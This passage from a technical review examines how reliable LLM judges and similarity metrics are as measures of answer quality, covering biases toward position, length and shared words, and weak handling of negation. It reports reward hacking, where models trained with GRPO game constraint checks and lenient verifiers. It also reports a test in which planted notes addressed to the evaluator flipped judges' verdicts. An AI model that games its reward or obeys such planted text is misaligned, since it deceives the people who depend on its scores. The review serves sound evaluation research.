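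The judges averaged 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least at 0.093. Judges detected wider claims (0.383) more often than more confident ones (0.262), and detected the removal of a word like "may" only 21% of the time.

All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The invariance figure covers changes to format, register and word order, but not length, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the longer versions said the same thing. The researchers predict that combining several judges would raise S without raising R, but they did not test this.

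Judges miss many changes, yet they often agree with human labels. This may be partly because the labels are somewhat predictable from the surface of the text. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and short runs of characters to predict which of two responses a dataset preferred, a task on which random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Labels guessed correctly |
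|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The paper gives a range of 55% to 67% for five datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates responses one at a time and has no such figure. RewardBench's designers tried to remove the advantage of long responses by limiting the length of the preferred ones. In the released dataset, the preferred response is longer in 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time.

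A judge that matches two-thirds of MT-Bench's votes may therefore have learned little more than what good answers tend to look like. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched about 79% to 85%, which suggests that they use more than these features. People may also have good reasons to prefer these features. A longer answer may be better because it answers more of the question, and the classifiers can't distinguish a preference for more complete answers from a preference for length itself.

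### More than one defensible rating

All these calculations assume that each response has one correct rating. The reply "I can't tell from what I have" has no single correct rating, because some published definitions count it as relevant and others don't. Suppose ten people must mark it as relevant or not, and they split five to five. They might all consider both marks defensible and have picked one at random, or five might be sure that it is relevant and five sure that it isn't. If a judge marks it as relevant, all ten people would accept that mark in the first case and only five would in the second, but their ratings are identical in both cases.

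Asking raters to select every rating they consider defensible would distinguish the two cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that a judge chosen in the usual way performed 34% worse than one chosen under a framework that allows for several correct ratings.

Disagreement between human raters can also make a judge look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (2024) separated items by how certain the raters were and, according to Narayanan's summary, found this effect on the uncertain ones. People barely agree with each other on those items, so a judge can easily match their level of agreement.

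### Where human-level agreement is good enough

Human raters also miss things, favor certain styles and disagree. A judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is a reasonable replacement for a single paid rater. Many judges already meet that standard on some tasks. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), pairs of human annotators had an average kappa of 0.801, and 27 of 54 judges came close enough to count as human-level, including GPT-4.1 at 0.792. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings correlated more strongly with the group average than those of 29 of the 36 human participants.

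Such agreement is enough to estimate what share of a kettle assistant's answers are relevant, to notice that an update has made them clearly worse, or to choose which answers a person should read first. A few wrong scores matter little for these uses, provided that the answers resemble those the raters scored and that the raters were judging the right property.

Agreement with human raters is not enough to justify replacing a panel of people with an automatic metric, since different people's errors partly cancel. The *Ad Insertion* study found that adding people to a panel substantially raised its correlation with the population's average, while averaging several LLM judges helped only a little. Agreement is also not enough to justify using a metric to block single replies automatically, separate two nearly equal models, or score anyone trying to raise their score. *Scoring Rules! Statistical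 and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) found that, among the conventional metrics it tested, LLM judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, correlated most strongly with human ratings, but their scores failed badly when someone manipulated the text.

A claim of human-level agreement also needs enough human ratings to support it. A correlation of 0.60 measured on 50 responses has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.75. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this uncertainty by selecting which responses people rate. The method draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its value on the full set. Over 15 datasets, this reduced the average error in estimated agreement with people by 18.7% compared with a random sample. The method works only to the extent that a subset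 typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

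## Experiments that alter the response or the pairing

Experiments that change one feature of a response and keep the rest the same can show whether a score depends on that feature, which agreement with human raters doesn't reveal. For example, if a relevance score rises when a researcher adds a meaningless sentence, the score depends partly on length. Some studies summarize the effects of such edits in two numbers, invariance and sensitivity. Others test for one particular influence, such as length, shared words or the order of two answers.

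### Answers to someone else's question

The simplest experiment shuffles the responses without changing their text. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as "What is the least stressful job?" Five small open models answered each question in under 50 words. The references were the replies people had posted, a median of 14 per question. All the questions date from September 2025, after the models' training, so the models can't have memorized the replies.

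Krishnappa and colleagues calculated each metric twice, once on the real answers and once after giving every question an answer that the same model had written for a different question. The second calculation gives the random-pairing baseline. Both calculations use the same answers, so length and style can't explain a difference between the two averages. The researchers used Cohen's d to measure the gap between real and random pairs, and also the largest gap between any two models. They call the first gap "validity", but this is narrower than the usual meaning, because a metric can detect a swapped answer without distinguishing a good answer from a poor one.

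| Answers from | Average words | Cosine similarity (%) | BERTScore precision, rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 28.8 | 27.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 29.0 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 28.6 | 19.1 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 28.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 29.2 | 16.7 |
| Random pairing, all models | 23.9 | 4.7 | 9.5 |

Cosine similarity, computed with the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, separates real from random pairs with a d of about 2, but the d between any two of the five models is below 0.1. BERTScore precision separates real from random pairs less well, with a d of about 0.8, but it separates Qwen2.5 from Llama 3.1 with a d of 0.63.

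BERTScore precision also ranks the models exactly by length, with the shortest answers first. Precision measures how well the reference covers the words of the response, and the human replies used as references average only 19 words. A 12-word answer can therefore have close matches for a larger share of its words than a 33-word answer can.

To remove the effect of length, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted one straight line predicting score from word count, using the answers of all five models. They subtracted each answer's predicted score from its actual score and compared the models on the differences. The largest d fell from 0.63 to 0.09. This control is slightly too strong, because it would also remove a real difference in quality that correlated with length. But it doesn't automatically erase every difference between models. For MoverScore, another metric based on word embeddings, the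 largest d only fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

The baseline also shows that a high raw BERTScore does not necessarily mean strong agreement with the human replies. The models' average F scores were between 85.3% and 86.6%, but answers to different questions scored 84.3%. The usual rescaling should bring unrelated sentences down to about 0, but it left the random pairs at 13.8%. One likely reason is that each answer's score came from its best match among all the replies to a question, and even an unrelated answer will resemble one of 14 replies a little. Developers therefore need to calculate a random-pairing baseline on their own data, with their own scoring rules.

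BART-large-MNLI, a classifier for contradictions, did worse. It labelled 23.9% of sentence comparisons as contradictions when the answers belonged to other questions, and between 21.8% and 35.9% when the answers were real. It found contradictions with the replies less often in Mistral's real answers than in random ones. Without the random baseline, a contradiction rate of 24% might have looked like a finding about the model.

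Three LLM judges (Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and Yi-1.5-34B) also used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the relevance of answers to 1,000 of the questions. Real answers averaged between 4.07 and 4.59 and random ones about 1.2, a difference with a d above 3 for every judge. The largest d between models was 0.40 to 0.57, depending on the judge. The models with longer answers got the higher ratings, so length affected the judges' ranking and BERTScore's in opposite directions.

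This doesn't prove that the judges reward length for its own sake. Their instructions asked how "directly and completely" an answer addresses the question, and a longer answer may well be more complete. Only Yi-1.5's relevance ratings had a noticeable correlation with the length of individual answers (0.19). The study has no human ratings, which could have settled the question. It also has no independent ranking of the five models, which are similar in size and may be similar in quality, in which case giving them all the same score would be correct.

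Random pairing is an easy test, because an answer about breakfast is off-topic for a question about jobs. A metric can pass by detecting the topic alone, and such a metric would also give a good score to the talk about limescale in the kettle example. The test would be harder with the kettle assistant's own traffic, where an answer to another customer's question is still about kettles. Mismatched pairs would then have much higher cosine similarities, closer to those of the real pairs.

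### Query words in irrelevant passages

A closer test of relevance keeps the topic and question fixed and changes only whether the text contains an answer. Most such experiments come from research on search engines, where a judge grades a retrieved passage. Words from the query are at least some evidence that a passage is useful, because its writer never saw the query. They are weaker evidence that a response is useful, because the model has read the prompt and nearly any response can repeat its words.

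Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, noticed that passages wrongly judged relevant often contained the words of the query. To test whether those words caused the error, they inserted a search query at a random position among 100 random words and asked nine judges to grade the result from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The correct grade is always 0. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these nonsense passages a 3, while GPT-4o almost never did.

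They then inserted queries into ordinary passages that both people and the judge had graded 0. GPT-4 raised its grade more often for these passages, but usually only to 1. Ordinary passages are harder to judge because a search engine had returned them for the same query, and they were often on a related subject.

The judges all date from 2023 and 2024, so the error rates describe older models. The more lasting result is that agreement with people didn't reveal the errors. GPT-4 agreed with human assessors about as well as people agreed with each other in earlier studies. Over 27 combinations of a judge and a prompt, the correlation between Cohen's kappa and the size of the errors on doctored passages was −0.68, so kappa accounts for less than half of the variation in these errors. Kappa also doesn't show which way a judge errs. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 called 53% of the ordinary passages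 relevant, whereas people called 33% relevant. Its "irrelevant" labels were right 92% of the time and its "relevant" labels only 56%.

### Overrating by newer small judges

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in four small open models: Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B. The judges graded passages from 0 to 3. Separately, they chose the better of two passages, comparing each pair once in each order. The results below are for search queries from 2019, and those for 2020 were similar.

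| | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade above the human one | 61.8% | 49.7% | 54.2% | 47.0% |
| Grade below the human one | 8.4% | 12.2% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Choice changes with the order | 43.7% | 32.0% | 35.6% | 45.4% |
| Worse passage chosen in both orders | 5.9% | 10.4% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Probability of its grade when rightly "relevant" | 0.987 | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.977 |
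| Probability of its grade when wrongly "relevant" | 0.989 | 0.881 | 0.932 | 0.976 |

All four judges graded too high far more often than too low. Most errors were mild, with irrelevant passages getting a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. When the judges only had to label each passage as relevant or irrelevant, they overrated 19% to 38% of passages. The share was lower still when Yu and colleagues converted the 0–3 grades into those two labels.

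Yu and colleagues count a judge's choice as a tie if it changes when the order of the two passages is swapped. A judge that picked at random would tie half the time, and would choose the better passage in both orders and the worse passage in both orders a quarter of the time each. These judges tied nearly half the time, but rarely chose the worse passage in both orders. They can evidently tell good passages from bad ones to some extent, but their choice often depends on position. Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, nearly a third of the comparisons ended in a tie.

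The last two rows matter for methods like G-Eval, which use a judge's probabilities to refine its score. The probabilities were almost the same whether the judge was right or wrong, and Gemma's were slightly higher when it was wrong. In about three-quarters of ties, the judge gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders, although the two choices contradicted each other. A developer couldn't use these probabilities to pick out the grades a person should check.

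Human assessors make mistakes too, so some of the "overrating" may be strictness or carelessness on their side. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a sentence at the start of passages that both the assessors and the judge had graded as irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used three different sentences:

| Inserted sentence | Answers the query? | Contains its words? | Grades afterward |
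|---|---|---|---|
| Orange cyprinids (the goldfish's family) keep getting bigger all their lives | yes | no | mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
| The terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | no | yes | higher for some judges; Gemma's about as high as for the real answer, Qwen's mostly 0 |
| "do goldfish grow" | no | yes, as the full query | mostly 3 from Gemma; Mistral and Qwen changed much less |

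A program that graded only on meaning would raise the first passage's grade and leave the other two at 0. Gemma came closer to the reverse, giving the top grade to the bare query more often than to an actual answer. The sentence about word grouping usually didn't affect Qwen's grades, so LLM judges, even small ones, aren't necessarily sensitive to shared words.

Yu and colleagues also take the scarcity of 3s in the first row as a failure to recognize meaning, which seems too harsh. On this scale, a passage with its answer hidden among extraneous material should get a 2. A sentence about goldfish in front of an unrelated passage fits that description, so only the 0s and 1s are clear errors.

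In another of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote passages to be shorter or longer, and switched them between active and passive voice. Changing the voice made almost no difference to the grades. Every judge gave shorter versions lower grades, while longer versions raised low grades and sometimes reduced high ones. Some of the lower grades could be correct, because a shorter version can easily drop the one detail that answers the query, and Gemini 2.5 Flash may have missed such omissions when it checked its own rewrites for changes in meaning.

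These results suggest a similar risk for responses, though neither study tested responses. Suppose the kettle assistant replied, "You asked whether your kettle's warranty covers limescale damage. Here is how to register your kettle." The first sentence does the same thing as the inserted query. Assistants often restate the question before answering, so a developer could test a judge by adding such a sentence to responses known to be irrelevant.

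### Opposites with similar embeddings

Shared words cause a related problem for embeddings, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but changes little else. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to embedding models learning to represent words by the contexts in which they occur, since a statement and its negation occur in much the same contexts.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a near-paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its own negation. The cosine similarities for four of the embedding models were:

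| Embedding model | With the paraphrase | With the negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The example is worse than average. Cao also took a large collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and negated the first sentence of each pair. The first sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in 99% of the pairs rated very different, 52% of those rated roughly similar, and 23% of those rated very similar. So a close paraphrase usually scored above a negation, but not reliably enough to grade single answers.

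The effect is stronger in longer sentences, since one changed word is a smaller part of the whole. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grants differed only in the words "very well" and had a cosine similarity of 0.96. After one was negated, the cosine similarity was 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, showed that such tests can also make embeddings look worse than they are. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. A test that compares reversals with paraphrases therefore changes the meaning and the wording at the same time. A fair test needs all four combinations, here for the reference "No, the warranty does not cover limescale damage":

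| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | "No, the warranty doesn't cover any limescale damage." | "Sorry, your guarantee leaves out scale build-up." |
| Opposite answer | "Yes, the warranty does cover limescale damage." | "Good news, your guarantee includes scale build-up." |

The usual test compares the top right cell with the bottom left one. Frias measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the same meaning scores above a randomly chosen text with the opposite meaning. Guessing gives 0.5. Nine embedding model configurations, each tested on two tasks, scored exactly 0 on the usual test in 13 of the 18 cases, meaning that they gave every reversal a higher similarity than every paraphrase. When Frias compared only texts that shared a similar number of words, the same configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.82. In the direct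 comparison of full reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the best two scored between 0.79 and 0.90.

This changes how to interpret the test by Mehta and colleagues, where BERTScore got negation wrong more often than right. That result may be partly due to the meaning-preserving rewrites differing more in wording from the originals than the negated sentences did. Some models' embeddings contain more information about negation than such tests suggest.

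The unbalanced comparison may be more realistic for a developer, though, because wrong answers often share more words with the reference than good paraphrases do. Frias also examined a working system that used a cosine of 0.60 as the cutoff for whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The system accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One, with a cosine of 0.96, replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug". The system did even worse on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should" than on negation.

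LlamaIndex's tool for grading answers by their similarity to a reference has a default cutoff of 0.8. On Frias's texts, it accepted between 43% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. A different cutoff wouldn't solve the problem, because the best cutoff for texts that share many words typically differed by 0.26 from the best one for texts that share few. Extra training may help more. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that training on synthetic examples of negation and hedging greatly improved an embedding model's results on negation tests, with little change on general ones.

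Frias's experiment has only ten pairs in each of the four cells for each task. A language model wrote the texts, and a single annotator labelled them. The results may differ for other texts, but the flaw in the usual comparison doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### Good answers to a neighboring request

The second kettle response is the hardest for an automatic metric. It is well written, true and on-topic, but it doesn't answer the question. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMBar, a benchmark that consists largely of such cases. Each of its 419 pairs contains one response that follows an instruction and one that doesn't, and the judge has to choose between them.

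One hundred of the pairs, called "natural", come from existing datasets, and the other 319 are adversarial. To make most of the adversarial pairs, the researchers took an instruction and found or generated a similar one that asked for something else. In the largest group, a weak model answered the original instruction and a stronger source answered the similar one, so the wrong response was often more polished. The researchers then discarded every pair on which ChatGPT-based judges gave mostly correct verdicts, and checked the rest by hand. Two experts who judged 80 pairs agreed on 94% of them.

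The table gives accuracy on all 419 pairs, averaged over both orders. The GPT-4 figures are averages of Zeng and colleagues' results for the separate groups, weighted by group size. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested the Qwen3 models and GLM-5.1, and Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested the others.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
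| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 (2023), plain prompt | 76.5% |
| GPT-4 (2023), best prompt | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 89.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 91.4% |

The best current judges are close to human experts. Two experts who agree 94% of the time would each be right about 97% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore probably still slightly behind, though a sample of 80 pairs is too small to be sure. Small judges, even new ones, are much further behind. On the adversarial pairs alone, *VERA* (2026) reports at most 59.6% for Qwen3-8B and 57.1% for Qwen3-14B before its training method raised them to 65.0% and 70.2%. GPT-4 had reached 73.1% on these pairs in 2023 with a plain prompt.

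Changing the prompt made about as much difference as three years of progress. GPT-4 did best with a prompt that listed general rules, such as putting the instruction ahead of other qualities, and had it write criteria and its own reference answer before choosing. Simply asking it to explain its reasoning first didn't help. With the rules in the prompt, doing so lowered accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that the explanations often favored the more polished response. The models in the table with built-in reasoning do better, so this result may apply only to older judges.

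LLMBar can't show how often a judge would make these mistakes in ordinary use, because its makers selected the pairs for their difficulty. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. If a is the share of real comparisons that resemble the adversarial pairs, then

expected accuracy = (1 − a) × 93.5% + a × 73.1%

This is 92.5% if a is 0.05 and 83.3% if a is 0.5. Zeng and colleagues don't estimate a, which would differ between products because some assistants answer a neighboring question more often than others. Similarly, the nonsense passages and the goldfish sentences show what can raise a score but not how often real text contains it. A developer can find out these frequencies only by having people read a sample of real responses.

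### Order and length in current judges

Swapping the order of two responses takes the least work of these experiments, because the correct choice stays the same. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B's choice changed with the order in 32% of pairs, compared with between 11.7% and 14.7% for four recent MiniMax models. If one response is correct, a judge whose choice changes is right in one order and wrong in the other. A rate of 14.7% therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of errors when a judge sees each pair once in a random order. Always showing a new model's response in the position the judge favors would be worse, because all those errors would then help that model.

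Padding produced a similar pattern. When Yang and colleagues added harmless, generic text to responses, the measured bias toward length was 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models. The padding adds no information, so this bias can't be due to longer answers being more complete, as the length effect in *RECOM* could be.

Repeating the judgment doesn't fix either problem. Yang and colleagues sampled Qwen3-1.7B's verdict five times for each pair on LLMBar and took the majority. This raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The model made almost the same mistakes every time. Judging each pair in both orders does help, because it exposes the cases where position decided the verdict.

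Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed answers without writing any text. DeepEval offers one of them, Jev, for scoring relevance. Jev scored 87.4% on LLMBar, matching GPT-5.6 run without reasoning. On RM-Bench, Jev's accuracy fell by 12.9 points when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, compared with 11.3 points for GPT-5.6. The other decision models lost between 15.0 and 33.1 points.

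Judges with similar accuracy can respond very differently to text aimed at them. Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong answer in each pair and counted how many previously correct verdicts changed. The note reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49.0% of those of Mercury-Decide, which had the highest LLMBar accuracy of the 14 models. It reversed none for DReX-Max, another decision model with almost the same accuracy as Mercury-Decide, and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

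## What happens when models are trained to raise the score

Training a model to raise a score can find weaknesses in the metric that nobody looked for, because the algorithm tries many variations of a response and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Editing responses can also show weaknesses, such as a score that rises with padding or a repeated query, but only if a researcher thinks to test for them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, or while making that quality worse.

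### Why training is a harder test

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge is biased if it gives higher scores for something other than quality, such as a particular phrase. This does little harm when the judge is used only for measurement and the bias affects every model about equally. But a model trained to raise the score can fill its responses with the favored feature, far more than any response in the sample on which people checked the judge. The judge's agreement with human raters on ordinary responses is then weak evidence of how well it scores the trained model's responses.

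Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO, which makes even small biases count. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, typically 8 or 16, and the algorithm converts each reward Rᵢ into an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Suppose the kettle assistant writes eight equally good answers, one of which ends with "This fully answers your question." The judge gives that one 0.61 and the others 0.60, so its advantage is 2.65. If it had been far better than the others and scored 1.00, its advantage would also have been 2.65, because the formula divides by σ. Responses in real groups usually differ in other ways too, which reduces the effect, but training can still amplify a bias of a hundredth of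 a point that would hardly matter in a comparison of two models.

To test this, Wang and colleagues deliberately built a bias into the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a set format. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the judge's score without the bonus stalled or fell.

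The model started exploiting the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. It first exploited features that already tended to accompany good answers. Self-praise, which was less common in successful early answers than in failed ones, took at least 460 steps on both datasets. If this holds more generally, models will be quickest to exploit biases toward features that are most associated with good answers, and length could well be one of those features.

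### Meeting the constraint without answering

A program that counts sentences checks only the constraint, though it may seem a safer reward than a judge because it doesn't favor particular phrases. Yoon and colleagues studied the consequences on IFBench. They measured constraint satisfaction with the loose, all-or-nothing score. For response quality, they averaged ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored from 1 to 10 how well a response answered the request without its constraint.

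Frontier models with higher constraint scores tended to get lower quality ratings. The models did well on plain requests, but those with the highest constraint scores lost the most quality when the prompt included a constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation for one plain request was rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The constraint-checking program gave this response full credit, but the judges rated it 2.00.

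The rating method may explain part of this pattern. A judge that doesn't know about a constraint could mistake compliance for bad writing, which would lower the ratings of models that comply more often. The judges' instructions also mention depth and creativity, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean that a response is irrelevant. But a response that consists only of five numbers is clearly irrelevant, and a proper explanation could easily meet the same constraint by containing exactly five numbers.

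Training on such checks makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. The 95,373 training prompts each had one to five constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints that a response met. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but average quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

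One request was to explain what a piece of code does without repeating any word more than five times, and the trained model passed with the response "config". Another asked for definitions of four kinds of music, in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The trained model passed with a list of the four names and no definitions.

The judge didn't see the constraints, but that can't explain the whole decline. Quality fell by 2.05 points where only the trained model met the constraint, but it also fell by 1.26 points where the original model had already met it. The same pattern appears in all three pairs of published OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared. The version after reinforcement learning meets more constraints but gets lower quality ratings than the version before it, although that training also included other tasks.

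When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B on constraint checks in 2025, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM to judge general responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt combined a math problem with required keywords and a minimum length, and the response only repeated the keywords. Adding a second reward, from a model trained to predict which responses people prefer, brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score was then only 30, so most of the improvement was lost.

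### The missing half of the reward

Bayes' rule shows what a constraint check leaves out. If x is the request, c the constraint and y the response, then

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the most probable response to the request and constraint together is the one that maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The term log p(c | y, x) reflects whether the response meets the constraint, which the program checks. The term log p(y | x) reflects how likely the response is as a reply to the request alone, which the reward does not measure. For the request "Does my kettle's warranty cover limescale damage?" and the constraint "Answer in one sentence," both "Kettle." and "No, the warranty excludes damage caused by limescale" pass the check. Only log p(y | x) would distinguish them, because "Kettle." is a very unlikely reply to that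 question.

Yoon and colleagues estimate this term with a frozen copy of the model from before the training. They average the log-probability that it gives to each token (a word or piece of a word):

ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) × Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here |y| is the number of tokens and π is the original model's probability for the next token. To remedy this, Yoon and colleagues tried rewarding a high ℓ by adding 0.1 × exp(ℓ) to the reward of any response that met at least one constraint.

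This failed because repetition is very predictable. If a sentence has an average log-probability of −1.5 and each repeat averages −0.1, ten copies average (−1.5 + 9 × −0.1)/10 = −0.24, which raises the bonus from 0.022 to 0.079. Qwen3-1.7B learned to fill its responses with repeated phrases. Their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality rating ended up even lower than after training on the checks alone.

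Their working version, called CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. The frozen copy scores both answers as replies to the request alone, which gives a lower bound ℓ₀ and an upper bound ℓ₁:

| Likelihood of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | share of constraints met |
| Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if the response meets any |
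| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

If ℓ₀ is −2.0 and ℓ₁ is −1.0, a compliant one-word reply at −5 gets 1, a compliant answer at −1.5 gets 1.1, and ten copies of a sentence at −0.24 get nothing. The bonus is small, but when every response in a group meets the constraints, it is the only difference between them and GRPO scales it up. The results for Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning show that both bounds matter:

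| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks plus likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

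Across all five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59, slightly above the original 4.51. Its gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half the gain from training on the checks alone, but much of that larger gain came from responses like "config". On three benchmarks with broader requirements, including AdvancedIF, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checks alone did so in only 14.

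A simpler precaution is to increase the penalty for straying from the original model, which GRPO usually includes. When the penalty was strong enough to keep Qwen3-1.7B's quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose by less than one point. Yoon and colleagues also tried a bonus for responses that a judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated highly. In the two settings they tested, this led to better quality ratings than CALIF but fewer satisfied constraints. The quality comparison favors the judge bonus because training and evaluation used the same rating prompt.

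Likelihood is only a proxy for the quality of an answer. CALIF would not prevent a wrong answer such as "Yes, the warranty covers limescale damage", which is about as likely a reply as the correct one. A single LLM judge rated quality in the training experiments, with no human ratings to check its scores against, and the largest trained model has 8 billion parameters. The examples are so extreme that people would surely agree that quality declines after training on checks alone, but they might not agree that CALIF avoids the decline completely.

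### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

A rubric can cover the content of a response as well as its format, so "config" would fail most criteria. But the reward then depends on a verifier that can make mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with two verifiers, GPT-4o mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The reward was a weighted rubric score. Three other judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but were not used in training.

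The researchers wanted to know how much of what the model had just learned was real. They compared checkpoints 25 training iterations apart and looked only at criteria that the verifier had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

For each criterion, w is its weight, N is 1 if the verifier credits it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three judges reject it. Suppose the verifier newly credits a response about a kettle for stating that the warranty excludes limescale damage (5 points) and for giving that exclusion as the reason (2 points). If all three judges reject only the second credit, the exploitation rate is 2/7, or 0.29.

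| Training verifier | Agreement with the judges' majority, medicine | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o mini, almost two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for things the judges couldn't find in the response. An agreement of 82.9% would have looked acceptable in many studies of judges. The rate also rose by about 25 points when Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model. The rate can rise when the verifier gives more false credit or when the model makes fewer real gains. Both probably happened here, since the reference judges' reward levelled off while the verifier's kept climbing.

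GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 false credits in the four main runs, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions:

| Why the verifier gave credit | Share of false credits |
|---|---|
| The response met only one part of a criterion with several parts | 32.9% |
| The response was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim | 21.1% |
| The verifier inferred a claim that the response never stated | 17.9% |
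| The main claim was there, but not the required reason or qualification | 16.6% |

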